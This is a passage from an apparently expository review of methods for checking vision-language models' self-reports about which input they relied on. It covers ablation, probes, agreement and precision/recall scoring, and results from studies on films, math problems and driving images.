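When two inputs normally support the same answer, deleting either one may change nothing. The experimenter can instead make the inputs point to different known answers and see which one the model follows. Chen and colleagues did this by giving each clip the soundtrack of another. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the sound question fell from 59.2% to 4.0%, while its accuracy on the visual question fell only from 94.9% to 94.1%. Its apparent ability to recognize sounds had come mostly from the picture. However, a model may weigh its inputs differently when they disagree, so this test is weaker evidence about answers the model gave when they agreed.

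An experimenter can also remove an existing conflict. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two online shop listings and decide whether they show the same product. It took matching pairs that a model had judged different, then copied the first listing's text into the second in one run and its image in another. If matching the text corrected the answer and matching the image did not, the study treated the error as textual. This works on a single pair, though identical texts may also push the model towards "same" simply because they are identical.

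The table sets out what each method can establish if the hotel film's genres change.

| Change to the poster | What a changed answer shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The answer depended on having the poster | The prompt may still refer to it or announce that it is missing |
| Replace it with a blank | The answer depended on the poster's content, or the model reacted to the blank | A blank is also a picture, and an unusual one |
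| Damage part of it | The answer depended on that part | The damage itself may confuse the model |
| Swap in another film's poster | The answer depends on which poster the model receives | The new poster adds false information |
| Choose a poster that contradicts the plot | The poster can override or add to the plot | The model may behave differently when its inputs agree |

### A lower score and a changed answer

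Most ablation studies report how much a model's average accuracy falls, but a self-report is about one answer. For example, if removing the posters from 100 films makes 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 40 answers depended on the poster.

In the film results, Qwen3.5 27B scored 67.9 with plot and poster and 65.7 with the poster alone, so the plot seems to have added almost nothing to the score. But for every open-weight model, with either input removed, at least 49.7% of the genre lists differed from the joint answer, even when both conditions used the same plain prompt. The discrepancy arises partly because the score gives partial credit for a partly correct list, while the comparison of answers gives no credit for a partial match.

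Removing an input can even raise accuracy. You et al. tested ten models on their shop listings with either the images or the titles removed. When the models had to find conflicting attributes in two listings, removing the images lowered mean accuracy by 8.8 points, while removing the titles raised it by 2.7 points, with gains in six models. When the models had to choose which rule, if any, made two listings different products, removing the images lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, while removing the titles raised it by 8.2 points, with gains in all ten models.

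The second task shows that the models did use the titles. Without titles, accuracy rose when the right answer was that no rule applied, and fell when one did. So titles helped the models find real differences between products but also led them to report differences that didn't matter. These effects partly cancel in the average, so someone looking only for losses could wrongly conclude that the models ignored the titles. For a single pair of listings, the title may have decided the answer, and in that case a model that reported this would have been right.

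The same distinction matters when an experimenter uses runs without images to choose test questions. Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. The filter left 23% to 26% of the questions when applied to three benchmarks with three models. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 61.5% before filtering and 15.4% afterward. The second figure is below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the filter keeps the questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer.

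B-Clean also keeps any question to which a model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image, even though that answer didn't depend on the image. Keeping these questions is reasonable for B-Clean's purpose, which is to rank models more fairly. To select questions for testing self-reports, it is better to check whether the two answers match, regardless of whether they are right.

### How far to trust the comparison

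An ablation is a sound check on a self-report only if the answer changes because the model lost information. The answer can also change because the altered input is unfamiliar. PandaGPT's incoherent replies to black frames are an extreme example. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may handle missing inputs poorly because, in most of their training data, all the inputs are present and agree. If so, some answers will change just because the input looks odd, and the ablation will overstate how much the model depends on the removed input.

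Removing an input also changes the prompt in other ways, such as its length and the description of the task. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the restored information from the model's sensitivity to any change in its input. That sensitivity can be large. When Chen and colleagues added 10,000 random tokens after the question, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the visual question fell from 76.7% to 63.7%, although the video was unchanged.

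The wording of the prompt also affects how many answers change. In their main comparison, Javadov and colleagues compared single-input answers from the self-report prompt with joint answers from the plain prompt. On the films covered by all the necessary runs, a median of 72.2% of the open-weight models' answers changed. When both sets of answers came from the plain prompt, the median was 60.6%. Removing an input still had a large effect, but the first figure alone would overstate it.

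A control can measure the remaining sensitivity by changing something that should not matter and counting how many answers change anyway. The film dataset has most of the material for this, because its 300 films have 625 plot summaries. An experimenter could replace one summary with another for the same film. If that changed 30% of the genre lists, a 60% change after removing the poster would be much weaker evidence that the answers depended on the poster. Two summaries of the same film may reveal different things, so this control would overstate the sensitivity somewhat. Javadov and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

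Some answers also change when the prompt stays the same. The open-weight models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical prompts should give identical answers. But the computer's free memory affects which requests the software processes together, and this alters the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting small rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In the repeated film run, 2% to 5% of answers changed each time.

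Noise of that size barely matters for the films. It could matter for classifying functions as even, odd or neither, where restoring an input changed only about 6% of answers in the wording experiment. Function answers are probably more stable than lists of genres, but the researchers did not repeat the function runs. Repeating the joint run for every model and task would show how many answers to expect to change without any ablation. Models that choose tokens at random need more repetitions. Asadi and colleagues, for example, used a temperature of 1 because one of the services they tested did not allow 0 for its reasoning models.

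Finally, some runs produce no answer. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 32 requests in the self-report study and GPT-5.6 Terra refused two, all of them with a film poster in the input. Qwen3.5 9B produced a usable answer to only 80.5% of the maximum-flow problems when it had both inputs, mostly because it ran out of its token allowance. Javadov and colleagues sensibly compared answers only for items where every required run had produced one. However, the missing items are unlikely to be a random sample, since problems that need more working are more likely to use up the allowance.

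### Probing the network

With ablation, researchers draw conclusions about the joint run from other runs. To examine the joint run itself, they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of an answer from the numbers inside the network.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect answers that may not have relied on the image. They ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer both times, in similar words, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model wrote that it was uncertain or could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside ambiguous cases. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic or style, they had another model reword each question four times, and looked for pairs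 with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels.

On these pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, a simple probe gave the correct label for 72.2% of answers from Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% from Qwen3-32B-VL. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 91.8% and 77.4%. So the network's activity with the image present carries some information about how the model behaves without it. But the simple probes make too many mistakes to settle a dispute about one answer, and the more accurate ones need a matched partner, which an ordinary answer doesn't have.

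The probes also depend on ablation, because their labels come from runs with and without the image. The "non-mirage-like" label depends entirely on what the model writes when the image is missing. A probe might therefore detect wordings that lead the model to notice a missing image, rather than detect that the model used the image when it had one.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that a model may produce a mirage either by answering from the text alone or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Ablation cannot separate these cases because the answers could be identical, but probes could eventually do so. As evidence for the two mechanisms, the researchers note that probes generally worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain little information, and less well on benchmarks with more informative text. This evidence is indirect, and they present the mechanisms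 as a hypothesis that still needs a causal test. One such test would alter the internal activity that a probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes.

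## Scoring the self-report against the ablation

After the ablation runs, the experimenter has two lists of genres for each single input, one from the model's self-report and one from its answer in the run. The score compares the two lists, and a badly chosen score can make an uninformative report look accurate.

### The attribution rule

Javadov and colleagues apply the same rule to both the report and the runs. The rule collects every input whose single-input answer equals the joint answer. If the joint answer for the hotel film is "Drama, Horror", the rule can give four results.

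| Plot alone | Poster alone | Inputs collected | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, Horror | Horror | Plot | Text only |
| Drama | Drama, Horror | Poster | Image only |
| Drama | Horror | None | Both needed |
| Drama, Horror | Drama, Horror | Plot and poster | Either suffices |

The stated attribution uses the single-input answers given in the model's self-report, and the executed attribution uses the answers from the single-input runs. Suppose that, according to the self-report, the plot alone would have led to "Drama, Horror" and the poster alone to "Horror", but the plot run returns only "Drama" and the poster run returns "Horror". The stated attribution is then "text only" and the executed attribution is "both needed".

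The prompt and the rule seem to use different criteria. The prompt tells the model to credit an input only if the answer would have been different without it, while the rule collects inputs that were enough by themselves. With two inputs, one run tests both criteria, because running the model on the plot alone is the same as removing the poster. If the answer stays "Drama, Horror", the plot was enough and the model didn't need the poster.

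This equivalence doesn't hold with three inputs. Suppose a model names a dog from a video, a soundtrack and a text that never mentions the dog. Removing the sound doesn't change the answer, because the dog is still visible, so the model didn't need the sound. But the text alone isn't enough. Testing whether the text is enough requires removing both the video and the sound, while testing whether the model needs the sound requires removing only the sound. The experimenter has to decide which question the self-report should answer and word the prompt to match.

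### Category totals and per-item agreement

Comparing each category's total among the stated attributions with its total among the executed ones can miss disagreements on individual films. Here are ten invented films for which the totals match perfectly.

| Films | Stated attribution | Executed attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Text only | Both needed |
| 4 | Text only | Either suffices |
| 5 | Image only | Either suffices |
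| 6, 7, 8 | Both needed | Text only |
| 9 | Either suffices | Text only |
| 10 | Either suffices | Image only |

Both columns contain four films in "text only", one in "image only", three in "both needed" and two in "either suffices", but the model misreported which inputs it used for every one of the ten films.

The experimenter therefore also needs per-item agreement, the share of films for which the stated and executed categories match. Here that share is zero. Accuracy scores can hide the same kind of disagreement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, could leave a model's accuracy almost unchanged while changing many of its individual answers.

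Per-item agreement shows how often the reports are wrong, but not in which direction. To find the direction, the experimenter can split each report into two claims, one about whether the plot was enough and one about whether the poster was. A claim gives false credit if the model reports that an input was enough and the run shows it wasn't. It withholds credit if the model reports that an input wasn't enough and the run shows it was. Javadov and colleagues call these errors false sufficiency and false insufficiency. The ten films yield 20 claims, of which five give false credit, five withhold credit and ten are correct. The same reports are therefore 0% right by category and 50% right by claim, so anyone publishing a figure needs to specify which measure they used.

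The two errors are equally common here because the self-report and the ablation give the same total credit. False credit minus withheld credit always equals the self-report total minus the ablation total. The totals alone don't determine whether there were five errors of each kind or none.

The difference between the stated and executed totals sets a minimum for how often the two disagree. Across all ten models in the film study, stated attributions exceeded executed ones by 23.3 percentage points for "text only" and 9.0 points for "either suffices". At least 32.3% of the stated attributions must therefore have been wrong, and the true share could be much higher. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that their totals don't imply per-item agreement. They report agreement, false credit and withheld credit for only two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, in a check on whether written reasoning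 changes the results.

High per-item agreement can also be empty. Suppose that either the formula or the graph would have been enough for 80 of 100 function problems, and that a model claims "either suffices" for all 100. It agrees with the ablation 80% of the time without distinguishing one problem from another. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, corrects for this:

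κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from shuffling the labels while keeping both sets of totals fixed. For this model it is also 80%, so kappa is zero. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as transit kiosk assistants, had the same problem when it compared its automated scores with human ratings. On four of its criteria, nearly every response earned the top score, so agreement could be high even when kappa was close to zero.

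### Predicted and executed change

Prospective reports need different measures. Suppose the model answers "Drama" from the summary alone, then lists the genres it would name if it also had the poster. If that list differs from "Drama", the model has predicted a change. If its answer differs from "Drama" once the experimenter supplies the poster, that is an executed change.

The predicted change rate is the share of films for which the model predicted that its answer would change, and the executed change rate is the share for which the answer did change. Javadov and colleagues define the gap as the executed rate minus the predicted rate. If a model predicts a change for 10 of 100 films and 70 answers change, the gap is 60 percentage points.

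A model that always repeats its answer has a predicted change rate of zero, since its two lists are identical. Its predictions are right for every film whose answer stays the same and wrong for every film whose answer changes, so they are 93% accurate if seven answers in 100 change and 30% accurate if 70 do. Neither figure measures self-knowledge, because the model does the same thing in both cases. The predicted change rate measures how often a model predicts a change instead of repeating its answer.

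The gap has the same weakness as the category totals. A model could predict a change for 40 films and change its answer on 40 others, and the gap would be zero. The gap also doesn't depend on whether the model named the right new answer. If the model predicts "Comedy, Drama" and the poster leads to "Drama, Horror", both lists differ from "Drama", so the film counts as a correctly predicted change. A stricter measure is the share of films for which the model's eventual answer equals the list that the prompt made it commit to.

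Javadov and colleagues report the median of the models' gaps between predicted and executed rates, which does not always equal the difference between the median rates. For example, if three models have predicted rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, and executed rates of 90%, 50% and 70%, the median rates are 10% and 70%, which are 60 points apart. But the models' individual gaps are 90, 40 and 50 points, with a median of 50.

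### Insufficiency claims as a detector

A model should claim that its input is insufficient when, and only when, the missing input would change the answer. Javadov and colleagues score this claim as a detector of executed change.

In an invented case with 100 inputs, restoring the missing input changes 70 answers. The model flags 12 of the 100 as insufficient, and the answers to nine of those 12 change.

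| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model claimed "insufficient" | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Model claimed "sufficient" | 61 | 27 | 88 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts explanations into the same four cells. A factor that influenced a decision is a true positive if the explanation mentions it and a false negative if it doesn't. A factor that had no influence is a false positive if the explanation mentions it and a true negative if it doesn't.

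Precision is the share of flagged inputs whose answer changed, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. That figure alone overstates how well the model judges its own inputs, because the base rate of change is 70%. Flagging 12 inputs at random would catch 8.4 changes on average, only 0.6 fewer than the model caught. Random flags would do at least as well as the model nearly half the time.

Recall is the share of changed answers that the model flagged, here 9 out of 70, or 12.9%. The other 61 are silent sufficiency failures. Recall has its own chance level, which is the share of inputs that the model flags, because flagging 12% at random would catch 12% of the changes on average. With only 12 flags, recall could not have exceeded 17.1%, even if every flag had been right.

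High recall is just as easy to obtain without any knowledge. A model that flags every input has a recall of 100% and, in this case, a precision of 70%, but its warnings are useless because every input gets one. Any report of the results should therefore give precision, recall, the base rate and the share flagged together.

The correlation between flags and changes, called the phi coefficient when both variables are yes-or-no, combines all four cells in one number. It is 1 for perfect flags, averages zero for random ones, and is 0.04 in the invented case. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes this measure for explanations in general, correlating whether an explanation mentions a word with whether that word changed the answer. The paper proves that a model can't score above zero on average without some information about which words matter. However, phi doesn't show which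 error is more common, and a driver whose car has lost a camera cares much more about missed warnings than about false ones.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for precision and recall, especially when ablation rarely changes the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested whether models answered "not enough information" when a search failed to supply the relevant article. The search succeeded for 97% of claims, so models that almost always gave a verdict had high accuracy but low precision and recall.

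Precision can also be based on very few flags, and it is undefined for a model that never flags anything. Javadov and colleagues report a median precision of 100% on the maximum-flow problems, but the model flagged nothing in more than half of the combinations of model and missing input. For the film results, the researchers reused a model's single poster-only response for every plot summary of the same film, so one flag can count up to six times. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling whole films instead of individual summaries.

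### Chance agreement

Matches that occur by chance set a minimum rate of agreement. This rate is a third for classifying functions, a quarter for a four-option driving question, and close to zero for maximum-flow problems. Javadov and colleagues put it at roughly 15% for film genres.

When some answers are more common than others, the experimenter can calculate chance agreement by multiplying how often the model predicts each answer by how often it gives that answer, then adding the products. For example, if a model predicts "even" for 50% of functions, "odd" for 30% and "neither" for 20%, and its actual answers are split 40%, 40% and 20%, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 36%.

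Luck affects the executed attributions as well. A model might answer driving questions properly with all six cameras but guess at random among the four options with only three. Each set of three would then reproduce the joint answer a quarter of the time. On average, one question in 16 would count as "either suffices" and six in 16 would appear to depend on one particular set, even though neither set had helped the model answer.

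A near-zero floor rules out lucky guesses, but a model can still score well by repeating the answer it gave with both inputs. If it gets 24 on a maximum-flow problem with both inputs, it can write 24 again as its answer from the matrix alone. That will be right whenever the matrix is enough, which for a capable model is most of the time. The self-report should therefore also be compared with a more demanding baseline, a strategy that always repeats the answer from both inputs.

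The formula for kappa works with this baseline too. Suppose a model's named answers are right 60% of the time on a three-way task. That is 40% of the possible improvement over the chance level of one third, but only 11% of the possible improvement over copying if copying would have been right 55% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) scale their results the same way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their baseline is how well another model predicts the answers without seeing the explanation.

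### When two genre lists count as the same

All of these scores depend on deciding whether two answers are equal. Equality is obvious for an integer or a multiple-choice option. For a list of genres, Javadov and colleagues count two answers as equal only if they contain exactly the same genres, in any order.

The rule is simple and needs no arbitrary threshold, but it is very strict. The classifier in *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) was right about 96.6% of individual labels, averaged over the labels, but produced exactly the right set for only about 31% of texts. Scoring label by label, however, would be much too lenient for genres. "Drama" and "Comedy" share no genre, yet they would match on 21 of the 23 possible genres because both omit the other 21.

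The Jaccard index avoids this by ignoring genres that neither list contains. It divides the number of genres that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. "Drama, Horror" and "Drama, Horror, Mystery" share two genres out of three, so their index is 0.67. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

Javadov and colleagues rescored the films, counting two lists as the same if their index was at least 0.75. That allows one extra genre on a list of three, or one missing from a list of four. It allows no change to a list of one or two, since the closest different list to "Drama, Horror" scores only 0.67. Films in the sample average 2.46 genres in the dataset, so if the models' lists were similarly long, the relaxed rule was often no more lenient than the strict one. This may help explain why the open-weight models' median executed change rate fell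 only from 72.1% to 62.9%.

The researchers also tried a threshold of 0.5, which they treat as an extreme case. It counts "Drama, Romance" and "Drama, Romance, Action, Horror" as the same answer. It would also match "Drama" with "Drama, Horror", so the hotel film's poster could add "Horror" without the answer counting as changed. At this threshold, 77.0% of the stated attributions became "either suffices".

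A new matching rule also changes the base rate, so the experimenter has to recalculate it before judging precision. With the threshold at 0.75, the median precision of the insufficiency claims fell by 2.0 points, but the base rate fell by 9.2 points, so the claims did better relative to random flags than before.

### Which prompt supplies the baseline answer

Asking for a self-report changes many answers, so the experimenter may have two different joint answers for the same film. Suppose the plain prompt produces "Drama, Horror", while the prompt that asks for a self-report produces "Drama, Horror, Mystery". The self-report gives "Drama, Horror, Mystery" as the answer the plot alone would have produced. This means the plot was enough for the joint answer in the same response. Comparing the self-report with the plain answer would misread it as a claim that the plot was not enough.

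Javadov and colleagues therefore build the stated attribution entirely from the self-report response, and the executed attribution entirely from plain runs. Each is internally consistent, but the two may differ partly because their prompts differ. When the researchers rebuilt the executed attributions from runs with the self-report prompt, the share of "both needed" for open-weight models on films rose from 41.9% to 54.1%. The models had claimed "both needed" for only 14.8%, so using plain runs made their self-reports look more accurate than runs with the self-report prompt would have.

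For prospective reports, the baseline is the single-input answer from the self-report response, because the model predicted whether that answer would change. Comparing it with a joint answer from the plain prompt can show a change that the missing input didn't cause. For example, the model might answer "Drama, Mystery" from the summary when it also has to report, but "Drama, Horror" under the plain prompt both with and without the poster. This would count as an executed change even though adding the poster under the plain prompt changed nothing.

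The remedy is to repeat the calculation twice, first with both answers from the plain prompt and then with both from the self-report prompt. The first describes the model as most people use it, and the second describes it under the prompt that produced the prediction. If a model's predictions fall short in both of these and in the original calculation, the difference between prompts can't be the whole explanation.

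## How accurate the reports were when tested

Javadov and colleagues found that many of the models' reports of which input they had used were wrong. The most common error was to claim that one input was enough when it wasn't. Theirs appears to be the only published study that compares such reports with the same models' answers after an input is removed or restored. The evidence is stronger for some tasks than others, and the film task, which produced the largest figures, is the hardest to interpret.

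### Ten models and four tasks

Eight of the ten VLMs have publicly available weights. Four are Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, and four are Gemma 4 models with roughly 2 to 31 billion. The two proprietary models are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the main experiment, all ten ran with thinking turned off, so they wrote no separate chain of thought before responding. With thinking on, some of the smaller models got stuck in loops or reached the 8,192-token limit before answering.

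Each task supplies two inputs. The film task pairs 625 plot summaries with the posters of 300 films. The 384 function problems give a formula and a graph, and the 128 maximum-flow problems give a network as a table of capacities and as a drawing. The 55 driving questions come with six camera images, split into two sets of three. Either input can be missing in the prospective test, so ten models, four tasks and two missing inputs make 80 combinations.

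The films and mathematical problems are older than the models, which may have seen them in training. That would undermine a test of whether the models answer correctly, but it does less harm here because the researchers compared each model's claims with its own answers. If a model recognizes a film from its poster, it needs the plot less, and the ablation will reflect this.

### Claims that one input was enough

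The table compares the attributions stated in the retrospective reports with the executed ones, using pooled results from all ten models. For the driving questions, the two camera sets replace text and image.

| Task | Text only (set A) | Image only (set B) | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, stated | 48.8% | 8.3% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Films, executed | 25.5% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 19.6% |
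| Functions, stated | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 92.6% |
| Functions, executed | 17.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow, stated | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 88.3% |
| Maximum flow, executed | 28.7% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 54.6% |
| Driving, stated | 30.4% | 27.2% | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Driving, executed | 21.6% | 14.3% | 4.9% | 59.3% |

On films, the models claimed "text only" almost twice as often as the ablation runs showed it to be true, and "both needed" less than half as often. On the mathematical problems, where text and picture carry the same information, they usually claimed that either would do. Although either is enough to solve the problems, the claim was often false for the models themselves, especially on maximum flow. As with the films, the totals give a minimum error rate: at least 12.6% of reports were wrong for functions, 33.7% for maximum flow and 21.7% for driving.

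Adding "either suffices" to each single-input category helps show which input the models misjudged, because the separate categories don't show this directly. Each sum is the share of items for which that input was enough, whether or not the other one was too.

| Input | Models claimed it was enough | It was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Film plot | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| Film poster | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Function formula | 98.1% | 98.8% |
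| Function graph | 94.4% | 81.8% |
| Maximum-flow table | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| Maximum-flow drawing | 91.4% | 60.4% |
| Camera set A | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Camera set B | 68.5% | 73.6% |

The error on films was almost entirely about the plot. Models claimed that the poster was enough about as often as it actually was, though possibly for the wrong films. On the mathematical problems, they overrated the pictures most, which fits their weaker scores when given only a graph or drawing.

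In the driving tests, by contrast, each camera set was enough on its own more often than the models claimed. Javadov and colleagues correctly note that the models too often named each set as the only sufficient one, but the models also claimed "either suffices" too rarely, and by a larger margin. Although lucky guesses explain some of this gap, the driving totals don't support a general tendency to give single inputs too much credit.

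### Agreement on individual items

The per-item figures cover only Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, two of the smallest models in the study. The table gives the median of the two models' figures with thinking off, and each report counts as two claims in the last two columns.

| Task | Stated and executed categories agree | Claims that gave false credit | Claims that withheld credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 41.9% | 25.5% | 8.3% |
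| Functions | 57.9% | 19.8% | 2.4% |
| Maximum flow | 27.0% | 42.6% | 6.7% |
| Driving | 44.6% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

On films, these two small models put more than half of their answers in the wrong category. If their category totals were similar to those for all eight open-weight models, shuffled reports would have scored about 25%, compared with the actual 41.9%. Cohen's kappa would then be a little over 0.2, so the models' reports contained some information about individual films, but not much.

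The higher figure for functions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always claimed "either suffices" would have done about as well. The two models almost never declined to credit an input. Of the inputs that failed to reproduce the joint answer, they correctly withheld credit from 6.4%. That percentage and the rate of false credit imply that "either suffices" was the right category for roughly 58% of the functions.

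Agreement was lowest on maximum flow, where asking for a report also reduced accuracy the most. Many of the reports on that task explain an answer that the model would not have given under the plain prompt. The larger models lost less accuracy and might have reported more faithfully, but the pooled totals don't show whether they did. The researchers plan to release their item-by-item outputs, which would settle this.

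### Predictions about a missing input

The prospective results come from models that had only one of the two inputs. Each figure below is a median over 20 combinations of model and missing input, with the range in brackets.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed change | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 9.6% (0.5–51.4) | 70.1% (51.0–92.6) | 58.1 points |
| Functions | 0.0% (0.0–2.3) | 7.4% (0.0–43.6) | 6.3 points |
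| Maximum flow | 0.0% (0.0–0.8) | 34.4% (0.0–81.7) | 34.4 points |
| Driving | 1.8% (0.0–18.2) | 28.7% (7.3–50.0) | 23.6 points |

Answers changed more than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations. In the other two, no answers changed. Neither model size nor model family made a consistent difference.

The count of 78 is weaker evidence than it seems. In 34 of the 40 combinations that used mathematical problems, the model predicted no changes. Executed change can't fall below zero, so a single changed answer was enough to include the combination in the 78. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. On films, the smallest executed rate for any open-weight model was 51.0%, well above the largest predicted rate, 38.2%.

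Comparing the two rates is also a problem because they can differ even when the model judges its chances correctly. Suppose a model has three of the six camera images and answers "A". It judges that with all six it would have a 40% chance of still answering "A", and a 20% chance each of answering "B", "C" or "D". If it has to predict one answer, "A" is its best choice, even though it has a 60% chance of changing its answer. Over 100 such questions, it would predict no changes and make about 60. The problem is worse for films, because "Drama" could change to any of several longer lists.

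Something like this may have happened on the driving questions. The models reported that their cameras were insufficient for a median of 16.5% of inputs, but named a different answer for a median of only 1.8%. For the two small Gemma models, the medians were 43.9% and zero. Many responses must therefore have stated that the missing cameras would change the answer, and then repeated the same answer. Under the terms of the prompt that is a contradiction, but it makes sense if a model can predict that its answer will change without being able to predict the new one.

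The sufficiency claim doesn't have this difficulty, because it is only about whether the answer would change. The answer usually did change on films. A model using only the rate at which its own answers change, with no information about the particular film, would have called its input insufficient nearly every time.

### How precise the warnings were

The models flagged a median of 11.6% of film inputs as insufficient. They had flagged only 13.9% of the answers that later changed, and the other 86.1% were silent sufficiency failures.

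| Task | Inputs flagged | Precision | Base rate of change | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 11.6% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Functions | 0.1% | 29.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving | 16.5% | 100.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

Javadov and colleagues conclude that models recognize insufficient inputs accurately but rarely report them. They attribute this to "a default towards claiming sufficiency" rather than the lack of an internal signal. The film results clearly show this default but give much less support to the claim that models recognize insufficient inputs accurately.

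Precision was 77.6%, compared with a base rate of 70.1%, the share of film answers that changed whether or not the input was flagged. For the open-weight models, the median difference between precision and the base rate across combinations was 6.4 points, so out of 100 flagged inputs, a typical model caught about six more changes than random flags would have. The differences ranged from 24.0 points above the base rate to 6.9 points below it, so at least one model would have done better to flag films at random. Recall was also barely better than chance, at 13.9% when the models flagged 11.6% of inputs.

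Some evidence supports the researchers' reading. When they lowered the Jaccard threshold to 0.5, so that only the larger changes counted, the median base rate for the open-weight models fell to 22.1%, while precision fell to 40.4%. The flags were then right almost twice as often as random ones, which suggests that models can to some extent identify the films that could produce these larger changes.

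A proprietary model, which the published ranges don't identify, also did better than the rest. Its recall on films was 77.8%, against 47.1% for the best open-weight combination. No model flagged more than 63.5% of its film inputs in either condition, so flagging at random would have given a recall at least 14 points lower. The ranges suggest that the open-weight median is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

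The warnings were most useful on driving, where median precision was 100% against a base rate of 28.7%, and recall was far above the share of inputs flagged. But this task was easier because the prompt named the missing cameras, and a missing front camera is a good reason to give a warning when the question is about the road ahead. The numbers are also small, since 16.5% of 55 questions is about nine.

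There were too few flags on the mathematical problems for precision to mean much. The researchers accept that claiming the drawing is sufficient is defensible for these problems, because a drawing of a network contains everything needed to find the maximum flow. But a model that can't read the drawing still gets the answer wrong, and its claim gives the user no warning.

### Other prompts, looser matching and thinking

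Because the original comparison mixed the two prompts, Javadov and colleagues recalculated executed change with the same prompt on both sides. The table gives medians for the eight open-weight models. Its last column shows how many single-input answers changed when only the prompt was different.

| Task | Predicted change | Executed, original comparison | Executed, self-report prompt on both sides | Executed, plain prompt on both sides | Change from the prompt alone |
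|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 8.8% | 72.2% | 71.0% | 60.6% | 59.8% |
| Functions | 0.0% | 7.6% | 12.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 30.9% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| Driving | 0.9% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 26.2% | 19.0% |

Executed change stayed well above predicted change with either prompt. It was higher in 63 of the 64 open-weight combinations with the self-report prompt on both sides of the comparison, and in 60 with the plain prompt. So the mixture of prompts doesn't explain the gap. The wording of the question doesn't explain it either, since changing the wording altered the size of the gap but usually didn't remove it.

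In the retrospective reports, using the self-report prompt throughout also widened the gap between the reported and executed shares of "either suffices". The executed share fell from 16.1% to 10.0% on films, from 79.3% to 73.8% on functions, and from 55.6% to 49.1% on maximum flow. The reported shares were 28.5%, 92.1% and 86.9%, respectively. The researchers kept the plain-prompt figures in their main results because these were more favorable to the models.

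Loosening the matching of genre lists to a Jaccard threshold of 0.75 made little difference to the film results. The median gap between predicted and executed change fell from 60.1 to 56.5 points. In the retrospective reports, the models' overuse of "text only" fell from 21.2 to 17.8 points and their underuse of "both needed" from 27.0 to 21.5. At the very lenient threshold of 0.5, the median gap was 20.8 points, but executed change still exceeded predicted change in all 16 film combinations. At that threshold, the models no longer overused "text only" and instead overused "either suffices".

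The thinking check covers only two models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. The researchers could rerun only the four smallest models with thinking on, and the two Qwen3.5 models among them lost up to 99% of their responses in some conditions. For the Gemma models, executed change exceeded predicted change in all 16 combinations, both with thinking on and with it off. The median gap across tasks was 42.1 points with thinking off and 40.9 with it on. In the retrospective reports, false credit barely changed, from 25.2% to 24.9% of claims. Category agreement rose from 27.0% to 39.0% on maximum flow and from 57.9% to 65.2% on functions, but fell slightly on films.

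Thinking had a large effect in one condition, when the two models had only a film's poster. E2B flagged 56.7% of inputs as insufficient with thinking and 5.9% without it, while E4B flagged 39.3% with thinking and 15.2% without it. Precision stayed high, at 94.6% and 85.8%. Javadov and colleagues take this to mean that the additional flags fell on films for which adding the plot would change the genres.

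Adding the plot changed 92.5% of E2B's answers and 83.6% of E4B's, so warning about films at random would have been only about two points less precise. Thinking made the models warn more often, which is an improvement when most answers are going to change, but it did not make them noticeably better at choosing which films to warn about.

The study didn't test the other four open-weight models or the two proprietary ones with thinking on. Results from two models this small aren't enough to predict how the others would do.

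### Answers that change for other reasons

Javadov and colleagues concede that, even with matched prompts, some answers may have changed because the models are sensitive to any difference in the prompt, and not because of the information in the restored input. They reply that their criterion is behavioural, so a model that committed itself to one answer and then gave another was wrong about its own behaviour, whatever the cause.

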